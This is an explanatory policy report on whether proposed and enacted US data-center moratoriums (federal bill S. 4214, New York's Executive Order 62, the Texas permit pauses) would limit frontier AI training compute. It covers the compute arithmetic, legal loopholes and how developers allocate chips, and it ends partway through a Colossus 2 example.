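# Would halting US data-center construction cap frontier AI training compute?

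## How buildings, chips and training compute are connected

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. Companies in the United States are building so many that lawmakers, governors and campaigners now propose a halt. Much of the support for a halt has little to do with AI models. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* calls for a temporary halt so that states and towns can write rules to protect residents from higher bills and pollution. Other supporters hope that a construction freeze, meaning any rule that stops new data centers from winning approval, breaking ground or opening, would also limit how much computation goes into the most advanced AI models. But a building permit controls only some of the steps that lead to a trained model.

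The November 2026 elections moved a halt to data-center construction near the top of Congress's agenda. Voters in 40 jurisdictions across ten states decided on data-center restrictions and approved nearly all of them, on the preliminary count in MeriTalk's *Chamber of Progress Urges Congress to Tighten Data Center Rules in 2027* (2026). In NBC's exit poll, 76 percent of voters opposed new data centers in their own communities. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and on November 17 a group of House members and members-elect demanded a national moratorium outside the Capitol (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had called for one in June (Siegel, *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, 2026). The bill they want, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria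 Ocasio-Cortez, would bar new data centers and the expansion of existing ones until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). President Trump's administration wants more data centers, so passage in 2027 is far from certain.

### Would a freeze slow AI? The opposing claims

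Sen. Bernie Sanders's office wrote in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the bill would slow AI development "to give democracy a chance to catch up", but did not say by how much or how. The economist Raghuram Rajan offers a mechanism in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*. He argues that if investors expect to have less computing power to earn money from over the next few years, they will have to limit how much of it goes into developing new models. Rajan wants a pause to buy time, and he expects US developers to continue some development throughout.

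Doubts about moratoriums come from quite different sources. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), a commentary published soon after New York became the first state to pause some permits, argues that such measures will not slow projects already under way or end the demand for computing power. It mostly covers state and local pauses and does not discuss training. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a LessWrong forum post by a writer who fears advanced AI, argues more directly that existing data centers would keep running, money would move into better research on current machines, and a full year's freeze might delay the most advanced AI by "a matter of months". David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, wants AI development to stop altogether, but his *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026)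 says that a moratorium on new data centers "isn't enough" and that governments need to target the chips.

None of these writers gives a more precise estimate than "a matter of months." Narrowing that down requires some knowledge of what happens inside data centers.

### What the machines do

AI data centers do most of their computing on AI chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations in parallel. The unit of this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip of the past few years, performs roughly 10^15 FLOPs per second. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips.

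Chips that work on the same problem have to exchange data constantly, so operators pack them close together in cabinets (racks). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, a little over two meters tall, that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove the heat from racks with such high power draw (rack density), so they need liquid coolant running through metal plates on the chips.

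Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use their chips for three kinds of work, one of which is training. In a training run, the chips pass a vast body of data through a model and adjust the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A frontier training run produces one of the most capable models of its time. Its training compute is the total number of FLOP it uses, which Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts at around 10^26 for recent models. Such runs last months. The statistician William Fithian guessed in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips.

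Experiments are the trial runs, dead ends and unreleased models that come before the final training run. According to Ostrovsky, they use many times as much compute as the final run. Inference is the work of answering users' questions once the model exists. One answer takes only about 10^14 operations, but ChatGPT alone has roughly a billion weekly users. Today's chips can do all of this work, so a developer can move a chip from inference to training a new model without changing the building.

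### Why gigawatts

People in the industry describe the size of AI data centers by their electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). Floor area is a poor measure because one rack can draw ten times as much power as another, and chip counts are misleading because each generation is faster than the last. Power is also hard to get. A site needs a grid connection or its own generators, and its cooling has to match its load, so the power supply determines how much computing the site can hold. One gigawatt is about the average electricity use of Seattle.

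A data center's gigawatt figure can refer to IT power, which reaches the computing equipment, or to facility power, which also includes cooling and other building loads. Epoch AI's *Data centers* puts facility power 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power. Some IT power goes to memory, network gear and the processors that manage the AI chips, and Ostrovsky reports that the AI chips use less than half of a site's power. Multiplying a site's gigawatts by the efficiency on a chip's data sheet therefore overstates how much computing the site can do. The record IT power for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

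### From power to training compute

Five quantities, multiplied together, give the training compute of a run:

> training compute = IT power × operations per joule × utilization × share given to the run × duration

IT power here covers all the computing equipment a developer can use, in any location. A watt is one joule per second, so multiplying watts by operations per joule (also called performance per watt) gives operations per second at full speed. Utilization is the fraction of that full speed the chips achieve over the run, which is lowered by idle hours, repairs and waiting for data from other chips. The share is the fraction of the developer's equipment used for this run rather than for experiments, serving users or other work. Duration is the length of the run in seconds. The product of these terms is the run's training compute in FLOP.

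Published forecasts use similar calculations. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* works in the opposite direction, using trends in training compute, hardware efficiency and run length to forecast how much power a run will need. EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, also treats chip efficiency, server and building efficiency, and duration separately in its forecast to 2030.

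Some round numbers show how it behaves. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, will manage about 2 × 10^21 operations a second on roughly a gigawatt of facility power. That is about 2 × 10^12 operations per joule, and somewhat more per joule of IT power. Take a developer with 1 GW of IT power at that efficiency, 30 percent utilization, half the equipment on one run, and a run of 100 days. The run comes to about 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Now leave the power alone, raise the share to 90 percent and let the run go on for 150 days. The total is 7 × 10^27 FLOP, 2.7 times as much, with no new building and no new chip. (The inputs are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic.)

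Share and utilization cannot keep rising like that, because neither can exceed 100 percent. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer that goes from using half of its equipment to using all of it adds about five months of growth. Raising utilization from 30 percent to 100, which nobody can do in practice, would add nine months. Duration has no such mathematical limit, but a developer that trains for two years will release an outdated model. Epoch AI names limits on training duration as the main reason power needs might grow faster than they have in the past.

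Operations per joule is the factor with room to grow year after year. Ostrovsky reports that the power needed to train a frontier model has roughly doubled every year. If compute grew fivefold a year while power doubled, the remaining factor of about 2.5 came from better chips, better utilization and longer runs. That figure is only a rough guide, because both growth rates are approximate and come from analyses written at different times. Still, it suggests that more than half of past growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from something other than extra power.

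### What a construction freeze reaches

A construction freeze directly limits only one factor, IT power, and does so after a delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the usual time to build a large data center at one to two years, although xAI finished its Colossus site in Memphis in 122 days. If a ban on new starts took effect in early 2027, it would mostly block data halls due to open in 2028 or later.

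Under a construction freeze, developers would still control utilization, share and duration. They would have only partial control over operations per joule. Chip designers will keep improving their products even if construction stops, but a developer benefits only by installing the new chips, and a freeze that also barred upgrades to existing halls could prevent that.

Rajan and the LessWrong post *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* disagree mainly about how scarcity would affect the share of compute used for training. Rajan thinks the share would fall because investors would want scarce machines to earn money from customers. The post argues that developers would do better research with the compute they already have. Scarcity could plausibly have either effect, and the effect may differ between a company that depends on this quarter's revenue and one with a wealthy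 parent company.

For a freeze to reduce training compute, powered buildings must also be the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage sets the limit at the time. Ostrovsky describes grid connections as a bottleneck for AI companies, but Rajan expects a construction slowdown to let the supply of chips and memory catch up, which implies that chips are short too. While a developer is waiting for chips, losing a hall that would sit empty doesn't reduce its training compute.

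Developers would have several ways around the limit:

- Projects that already have approval may be allowed to finish, an arrangement known as grandfathering.
- Owners can retrofit existing halls, replacing the computers, power gear or cooling inside them.
- Cryptocurrency mines and factories with large power connections can become AI data centers.
- US companies can build or rent capacity abroad.
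- Several sites can train one model together over fiber-optic links.
- Reallocation can move chips from users and experiments to the frontier run.
- A run can simply last longer.
- Better algorithms can raise effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date.
- Developers can improve models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training adjusts it according to how well it did.
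- They can also spend more inference-time compute, the compute a finished model uses while it answers, including any long reasoning beforehand.

### Three things "cap" can mean

In the strictest sense, a cap is a fixed number of FLOP that no training run exceeds while the rule lasts. A construction freeze would produce one only if IT power and the other four factors all stopped growing. The evidence would be that the largest run stayed the same size for several years even though developers had the money and the desire to train bigger models. The "hardwired" pause that Krueger and 26 colleagues propose is a more direct way to set a ceiling. Factories would stop making chips that can train models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones, while governments tracked existing training chips.

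A cap can also mean slower growth. Runs would keep getting bigger, but by less each year than without the freeze, and the gap would widen for as long as the freeze lasted. The evidence would be a growth rate that falls well below fivefold a year and stays there, preferably with a bigger fall among developers that depend on US construction than among those that do not. That comparison is necessary because growth may slow anyway, so a slowdown in 2028 would not by itself show that a freeze was the cause. Epoch AI, using figures up to mid-2025, estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it, enough to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The same analysis found that training runs could keep growing at the old pace for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of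 their compute. Money may also run short. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, point out that AI stocks were falling before the election, and they cite an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 against $3.6 trillion in related revenue.

The weakest kind of cap is a delay, in which growth dips and then runs faster than before until compute is back on its old trend. The LessWrong post predicts this because it expects developers to use the pause to build up energy supplies for when construction resumes. One reader's comment on the post warns that a sudden supply of compute during the catch-up could quickly yield dangerous systems that nobody knows how to handle. While a freeze is in force, a delay looks the same as slower growth. The two can be told apart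 by the growth rate in the years after the freeze ends, or earlier by signs that developers are stockpiling chips, sites and generating capacity to use once they can build again.

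## What proposed and enacted US freezes stop

The wording of a freeze determines how many ways around it remain. A rule that stops regulators from issuing permits doesn't affect a data center whose owner already has them, but a rule against construction can halt that project partway through. New York and Texas have adopted freezes on permits and grid connections, and a bill in Congress would go much further.

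### The federal bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) on March 25, 2026, and its House companion, H.R. 9442, followed on June 24. Sanders's office described the legislation as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", and the bill's findings quote the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. But the sections with legal force restrict buildings, equipment and chip exports, and contain no limit on training.

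Section 3 defines an AI data center as the buildings, equipment, structures and "other stationary items, such as server racks" on one site, or on connected sites, under common ownership or control. The bill covers such a site if it meets either of two tests. The use test covers any site "used for the development or operation of artificial intelligence models at scale", but the bill doesn't define "at scale". The equipment test covers a site, whether or not anyone runs AI there, if it has more than 20 MW of capacity or peak load and either can deliver 20 kilowatts or more to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid. Twenty kilowatts is about twice what an ordinary rack draws and less than a fifth of what an Nvidia AI rack draws.

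The 20 MW threshold is low for frontier training. The bill does not distinguish IT power from facility power, but a site's "total peak power load" most naturally means facility power. With the 20 to 50 percent overhead that Epoch AI reports, a 20 MW facility has 13 to 17 MW of IT power, enough for at most 170 of Nvidia's racks, or about 12,000 GPUs. Fithian's guess for GPT-6 Astra was more than 100,000 chips. Any single site that could train a frontier model would therefore easily meet the equipment test.

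The bill is less clear about smaller sites. Its use test is written in the present tense, so an unfinished building may not meet it. Read literally, the bill might let a company finish a 15 MW hall but forbid upgrades once AI work began there. Converting a cryptocurrency mine that falls outside both tests today into an AI data center looks like construction of a new one, but the text is ambiguous.

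From the day the bill becomes law, "construction or upgrading" may not "commence or proceed" at any site that meets the definition. The word "proceed" extends the ban to projects already under way, and the bill has no exemption for them, even if the developer has poured a foundation or signed a power contract. Because the bill defines racks as part of the data center, the ban probably also covers adding them to a finished building. An owner who had filled half of a hall by the day of enactment would then have to leave the other half empty.

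### Does a server swap count as upgrading?

Chips go out of date long before buildings do, so much depends on what counts as "upgrading", which the bill does not define. For example, it is unclear whether an owner would be upgrading a running hall by replacing its racks of 2024 chips with racks of 2027 chips that do twice as much work per watt, on the same grid connection.

There is a good case that an owner who replaces the computers has upgraded the data center. The definition includes equipment and server racks, so installing better racks improves the data center. The ban also covers "existing" sites, and replacing computers is among the most common ways to improve one. Lawmakers who stressed the dangers of AI in their findings would presumably want to stop such replacements too.

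The case against applying the bill to new computers in existing racks relies on other parts of the text. The bill's official title and the heading of section 3 mention only the construction of new data centers. Its conditions for later upgrades concern utility bills, pollution, local consent and union jobs, which are more relevant to building work and larger power loads than to new computers. And "stationary items" describes a rack bolted to the floor more naturally than a removable tray of chips, so an owner might be allowed to keep the racks and swap the trays.

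The broad reading looks somewhat stronger. Replacing a failed GPU with the same model would probably count as a repair under either reading. The bill doesn't expressly authorize any agency to write a definition, so judges would have to settle the question, perhaps after years in which some owners went ahead while more cautious ones waited. If judges adopted the narrow reading, operations per joule could keep rising in every hall that already has power, and so could training compute.

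### Exports, enforcement and the end of the freeze

Section 4 of the bill addresses the most obvious way around a construction ban, which is to put the chips in another country. It would require the Commerce Department to block exports of chips, computers, networking gear and data storage for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would impose in the United States. Probably no country has such laws now, so the export ban would start out close to worldwide. Because companies could neither install new chips at home nor ship them abroad, the bill has a much better chance of limiting training compute than a construction ban alone would have.

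The export ban also has gaps. It covers hardware but does not mention remote access, so a US developer could still rent computers already abroad. Most advanced AI chips are also made in Taiwan, and a chip shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia is never exported from the United States. However, the ban extends to "reexport", a term taken from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and current US rules already cover some foreign-made chips that depend on American technology. The number of foreign shipments the Commerce Department could stop would depend on how it used those powers.

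The Department of Energy would enforce the construction freeze through subpoenas, written questions and inspections, and could make future permits conditional on compliance. The bill sets no fines. The department would also publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy and water use, emissions, noise, wages and financing. The reports would not cover chip counts or training compute, so they would not show whether the largest training runs had stopped growing.

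The freeze has no end date. It would last until Congress passed laws meeting a long list of conditions, and one of those laws would have to end it in express words. The conditions include:

- federal approval of AI products before release;
- policies to prevent AI from displacing workers, and to share AI companies' wealth with the public;
- guarantees that new or upgraded data centers will not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies;
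- power for affected communities to reject a project.

A later Congress could ignore the list, because any statute can repeal an earlier one. In practice, the freeze would last until Congress and a president agreed on a replacement or gave up on the idea. Developers couldn't know the end date in advance, so they would struggle to justify buying land, turbines and chips for when building resumed.

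### New York's order

Governor Kathy Hochul's Executive Order 62, signed on July 14, is far narrower. It applies to data centers that "consume or can consume" at least 50 MW (quoted in Linklaters, *New York becomes first U.S. state to impose a statewide data center*, 2026). For those sites, the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) must hold in abeyance, neither granting nor rejecting, any application for a discretionary permit for "construction or expansion" (Kosek and Lee, *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, 2026).

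Foley's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) lists the exceptions to the state's order. Any application that the DEC had marked complete before July 14 proceeds under the old rules. The order exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care, education or specified kinds of research. It does not affect local permits, so a project that needs only zoning and building approval from a town can continue. The more than 130 data centers already operating in the state can keep running, and their owners can replace servers if that doesn't require a new DEC permit.

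New York's order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley, although news reports often call it a one-year ban. It lasts until the Department of Public Service submits its final study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and host communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year. Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026) notes that the order "does not prohibit data center development".

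A developer could also build several sites just under the 50 MW threshold in different towns. Each would have 33 to 42 MW of IT power, enough for about 30,000 GPUs at the upper end. On June 4, the state legislature passed a bill with a lower threshold, which would halt state permits for data centers of 20 MW or more for one year, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul issued her own order instead of signing that bill, and Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicted that she would veto the bill by the end of the year.

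### The Texas pauses

Texas paused approvals at two agencies, and the pauses began and ended at different times. On August 3, Governor Greg Abbott told the Public Utility Commission and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, to audit every data center advancing toward a grid connection. Some data centers had failed to answer a state survey on their water and power use. The governor's announcement, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026), said that no project could move forward until the audit was complete. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Imposes New Audit Requirement for Data Center Projects* (2026) puts the requests then before ERCOT at about 474 GW. That figure is measured at the grid connection, so it is closer to facility power than to IT power.

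According to Pillsbury's *Texas Data Center Interconnections*, ERCOT responded the same day by holding back the notices due on August 7 for Batch Zero, its first study of large connection requests as a group, and the commission approved looser deadlines on August 20. ERCOT later said that no large data center would be approved to come online until after the November elections, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

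A pause on grid approvals doesn't stop a developer that generates its own electricity. The state could anticipate this problem. *Texas Data Center Review Delays Batch Zero* (Lahoti and Suazo, 2026) reports that the audit covered whether each project would rely on ERCOT or bring its own power. But a site with gas turbines still needs an air permit from the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which also handles stormwater permits for building sites. On September 21, Abbott told TCEQ to hold its data-center permits until ERCOT finished its review.

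Foxhall (2026), in *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*, reports that two environmental groups found in October that TCEQ was still clearing construction permits for data centers during that second pause. The agency then suspended the permits (17, according to Tom's Hardware's *Texas lifts freeze on 1,800+ data center projects in Greg Abbott U-turn*) and shut down its automated filing system so that staff would have to review paper applications.

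Abbott lost his reelection on November 3. Ten days later his office notified TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities, and the agency resumed normal permit reviews after an environmental pause of less than eight weeks. TCEQ has since issued an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data center at Starbase, according to a Politico report cited in FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. The grid audit is still open. Foxhall reports that ERCOT had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects by early November and will give the commission its full findings on December 10, for discussion on December 17.

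Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa, who takes office in January, has promised an immediate moratorium until state lawmakers pass stricter rules. She has not published a text, so it is unclear whether it would repeat Abbott's hold on approvals or also stop sites under construction. Tom's Hardware reports that developers are already hurrying to get permits before she takes office. A freeze on approvals encourages this rush because it spares everyone who applies early enough. Other states may follow. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may move faster than Congress.

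Towns and counties can stop projects that state orders miss, because they control zoning and building permits. A local moratorium usually suspends new applications within one jurisdiction for a set period. Residents can also block a project without a moratorium. Amazon dropped plans for four data centers in Northern Virginia after a public outcry, according to Tom's Hardware. A single local ban mostly moves construction, because the developer can train on the same chips in a place that wants the data center, but enough bans would eventually use up the good sites.

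### Vested rights

Any freeze that covers projects in progress conflicts with the developer's vested right, a legal claim to finish a project because approval or substantial work came before the rule changed. In *Town of Orangetown v. Magee* (1996), New York's highest court ruled that landowners had a vested right to construct an industrial building. They held a permit and had spent more than $4 million on the project when the town, after neighbors objected, revoked the permit and changed the zoning.

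A New York data-center owner with a valid permit and a poured foundation could make the same argument against a new local ban. An owner who had bought land and ordered transformers but had no permit yet usually could not, no matter how much they had spent. Other states set different thresholds. Hochul's order is more generous than the *Magee* test because it protects developers who had only a complete application.

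Vested rights would be a much weaker defense against Congress, because the doctrine comes mainly from state law, which a federal statute can override. An owner with a half-built hall would probably have to argue that the freeze takes private property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. That case concerned a temporary halt on undeveloped lots, so an open-ended freeze on a site with billions of dollars already in it would be harder for the government to defend. Even an owner who won would more likely receive compensation than permission to build. Congress could avoid these suits by adding grandfathering, but that would let the projects nearest completion go ahead.

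### Where the bills stand

As of December 4, neither version of the federal bill has become law. S. 4214 went to the Senate Commerce Committee and H.R. 9442 to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Foreign Affairs. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), listed no further action at the end of August. Both bills lapse when the new Congress convenes on January 3, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 Senate votes that usually end a filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto. Jim McGovern, an original cosponsor, is the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, which controls what reaches the floor, according to the Times Republican. But Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had distanced himself from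 a moratorium as of July, according to *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026). Narrower bills may go first. Representative Greg Landsman plans a package on electricity costs, water and secrecy, according to *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026). A bill from Representative Maxine Dexter would bar data centers from certain federal land unless Congress approved them, according to TechRadar's *'Public lands belong in public hands'*.

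### Four freeze designs

The measures above differ mainly in the stage at which they stop a project. The table sorts them into four designs, from loosest to strictest. S. 4214 appears under both C and D because where it belongs depends on what "upgrading" means.

| Design | What stops | What can continue | Closest real text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No new approvals | Projects still waiting for a permit or grid connection | Approved projects, even if work has not begun; upgrades that need no new permit | New York's order, for DEC permits at 50 MW and above; the Texas pauses at ERCOT and TCEQ; typical local moratoria |
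| B. No new starts | Projects without approval, and approved projects where work has not begun | Sites under construction; upgrades to existing halls | None of the measures above; S. 4214 would come close without "or proceed" and its ban on upgrading |
| C. All building stops | All new construction and expansion, including work in progress | Existing halls, including new servers inside them | The U.S. Senate bill, if "upgrading" leaves out server swaps |
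| D. Building and upgrades both stop | All construction and expansion, plus better servers, power gear or cooling in existing halls | Existing halls with the machines they have, and like-for-like repairs | The U.S. Senate bill, if "upgrading" includes server swaps |

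## Accounts of how AI developers use their compute

None of the four designs restricts what owners run on the chips they already have, so a developer could still move more of them to its largest run. How much compute that would add depends on how large today's frontier runs are compared with the stock of chips, and on what the developer would have to give up.

### The stock and its owners

The best public estimates of the stock of AI chips come from Epoch AI, which counts them in H100-equivalents. This unit compares a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with that of an Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts Google's seventh-generation TPU, the company's in-house AI chip, as about 2.3 H100s.

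Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips can take months to be delivered and installed. About 16 million were in operation if the lag is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two.

According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025, or roughly 14 million of the 20 million, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent nearly all their computing power from cloud companies.

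Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, not where they are. The big American companies often build data centers abroad, so the 71 percent is not the share of chips on US soil. The figure also excludes smaller American owners such as the cloud company CoreWeave, so the total American-owned share is higher. Location hardly matters for reallocation, because a US developer can train on chips in Finland as well as in Ohio. It does matter for how much future growth a US freeze would stop, which these ownership figures can't show.

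In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added estimates of how much computing power each of the five largest frontier developers uses for all purposes:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
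| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38 percent of those in operation if the total is 16 million. The rest run recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, image and video generators, and other workloads.

OpenAI's figure is one of the firmer ones because OpenAI has published its total data-center power, which tripled during 2024, from 0.2 to 0.6 GW, and had reached 1.9 GW when 2025 ended. OpenAI describes this as the capacity of its data centers, so it is probably facility power. Epoch AI converts the power into chips by assuming a mix of Nvidia generations. OpenAI's cloud spending gives a similar answer. The press reported that it spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which would rent about 900,000 H100-equivalents all year at a typical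 price of $2 per H100-hour. That falls between the 386,000 that OpenAI had at the start of the year and the 1.74 million it had at the end.

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company publishes how it divides its chips between its AI lab, its advertising business and, in Google's case, its cloud customers. The worldwide total has other weaknesses: it leaves out chips smuggled into China, and Epoch AI bases it mostly on chipmakers' revenue, which they record when they deliver to an immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic exclude the chips that Microsoft, Amazon and Google use to run those developers' models for their own cloud customers. Epoch AI thinks including these chips would add about a quarter to each estimate.

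These figures are also a year old. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, and in May Epoch AI expected about the same growth in 2026. Epoch also cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW of data-center capacity by the end of this year, again probably measured as facility power. Newer chips do more work per watt, so this capacity would provide about four times as much computing power as in December 2025. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is consistent with this growth. It reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing about fourfold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

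### Where the compute goes

The best-known account of a developer's spending covers OpenAI in 2024 and is now mostly of historical interest. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI had shown investors that September. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving users, and $1 billion as one year's share of research compute costs that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and total research and development (R&D), including training, at $5 billion.

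To see how much of the $5 billion went to final training runs, Epoch AI estimated the cost of the models that OpenAI released or announced from the end of March 2024 to the end of March 2025. This window is slightly later than the spending because developers finish training a model some time before they release it. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour each. For most of the others, it estimated the number of operations and converted that to dollars. The final runs came to about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D spending and about 7 percent of OpenAI's total compute spending. The rest of the R&D money went to experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released.

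Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. They had also published most of their models, which made it possible to check whether OpenAI was unusual. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's R&D compute spending and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's, against 9.6 percent for OpenAI. Without one video model, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent. Final runs probably made up a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments waste more machine time on failed jobs and waiting.

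A developer could not make its largest run ten times bigger by putting all its R&D compute into it, because the 10 percent is a share of a whole year's spending and a run lasts only part of a year. For example, a run that uses 40 percent of the R&D chips for three months uses 10 percent of the year's R&D compute, and taking over the other R&D chips for those months would make it at most 2.5 times bigger.

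GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much of a developer's compute a frontier training run uses while it is under way. OpenAI went from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 at the end of 2024, so it had around 200,000 in the middle of the year. GPT-4.5 probably trained from May to September. If it used 40,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, it took up 20 to 50 percent of OpenAI's compute, and moving all the rest to the run would have multiplied the run's compute by two to five at most.

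It is less clear what has happened since then. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had far more chips by then. OpenAI's training runs were evidently not growing with its stock of chips, so at least in that period, a shortage of data centers cannot have limited the size of the final run. Epoch AI also expected this to leave more compute available relative to the size of runs, so that training compute could grow quickly again.

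Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users over 2025 as a whole. OpenAI's accounts suggest a higher share for R&D. The journalist Ed Zitron, in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported on leaked audited documents, which the Financial Times verified. According to TechSpot, OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on R&D in 2025, including $10.59 billion paid to Microsoft, and its cost of revenue, which includes serving paying customers, was $7.5 billion. If the Microsoft payments were mostly for renting computers, R&D accounted for closer to two thirds than half of a $16 billion cloud bill. But R&D spending also covers salaries, and companies can record the cost of serving free users under other headings, so the accounts are only a rough guide to how OpenAI divided its compute.

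Anthropic gave a more recent split in the registration statement it filed in October for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculated that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion (27 percent), and free access to Claude cost perhaps another $640 million. At least $5.93 billion (66 percent) went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, up from about 51 percent in the first half of 2025.

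Anthropic does not say how much of the 66 percent went to final runs. If final runs took the same 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute that Denain and Wu found at the other three companies, they used 6 to 15 percent of Anthropic's total compute. Anthropic's own use of Claude may be a growing part of the remaining R&D compute, since Claude now writes code and runs experiments at the company.

None of these companies publishes how much of its compute goes to reinforcement learning, which has become a larger part of training since 2024. For OpenAI's 2024 reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took compute equal to 1 to 30 percent of that spent on the underlying model, a wide range that mostly reflects how little is known. Forecasters have relied on judgment to estimate the rest. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that a leading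 company will eventually devote about 35 percent of its compute to experiments, 20 percent to synthetic data, 20 percent to training runs, 20 percent to outside customers, and the remainder to running AI systems that do research.

### Ninety days on Colossus 2

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis had about 946 MW of IT power in September 2026, the most of any operating AI data center in Epoch AI's ranking. Suppose SpaceXAI used the whole site for a single training run.

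If the site holds only Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, in racks of 72 that draw about 130 kilowatts each, 946 MW supports about 7,300 racks, or 524,000 GPUs. Each GPU performs 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit number format common in training, so the site's peak is 1.3 × 10^21 operations a second. That is equivalent to about 1.3 million H100s, close to the 1.4 million that Epoch AI reported in May as the site's target.

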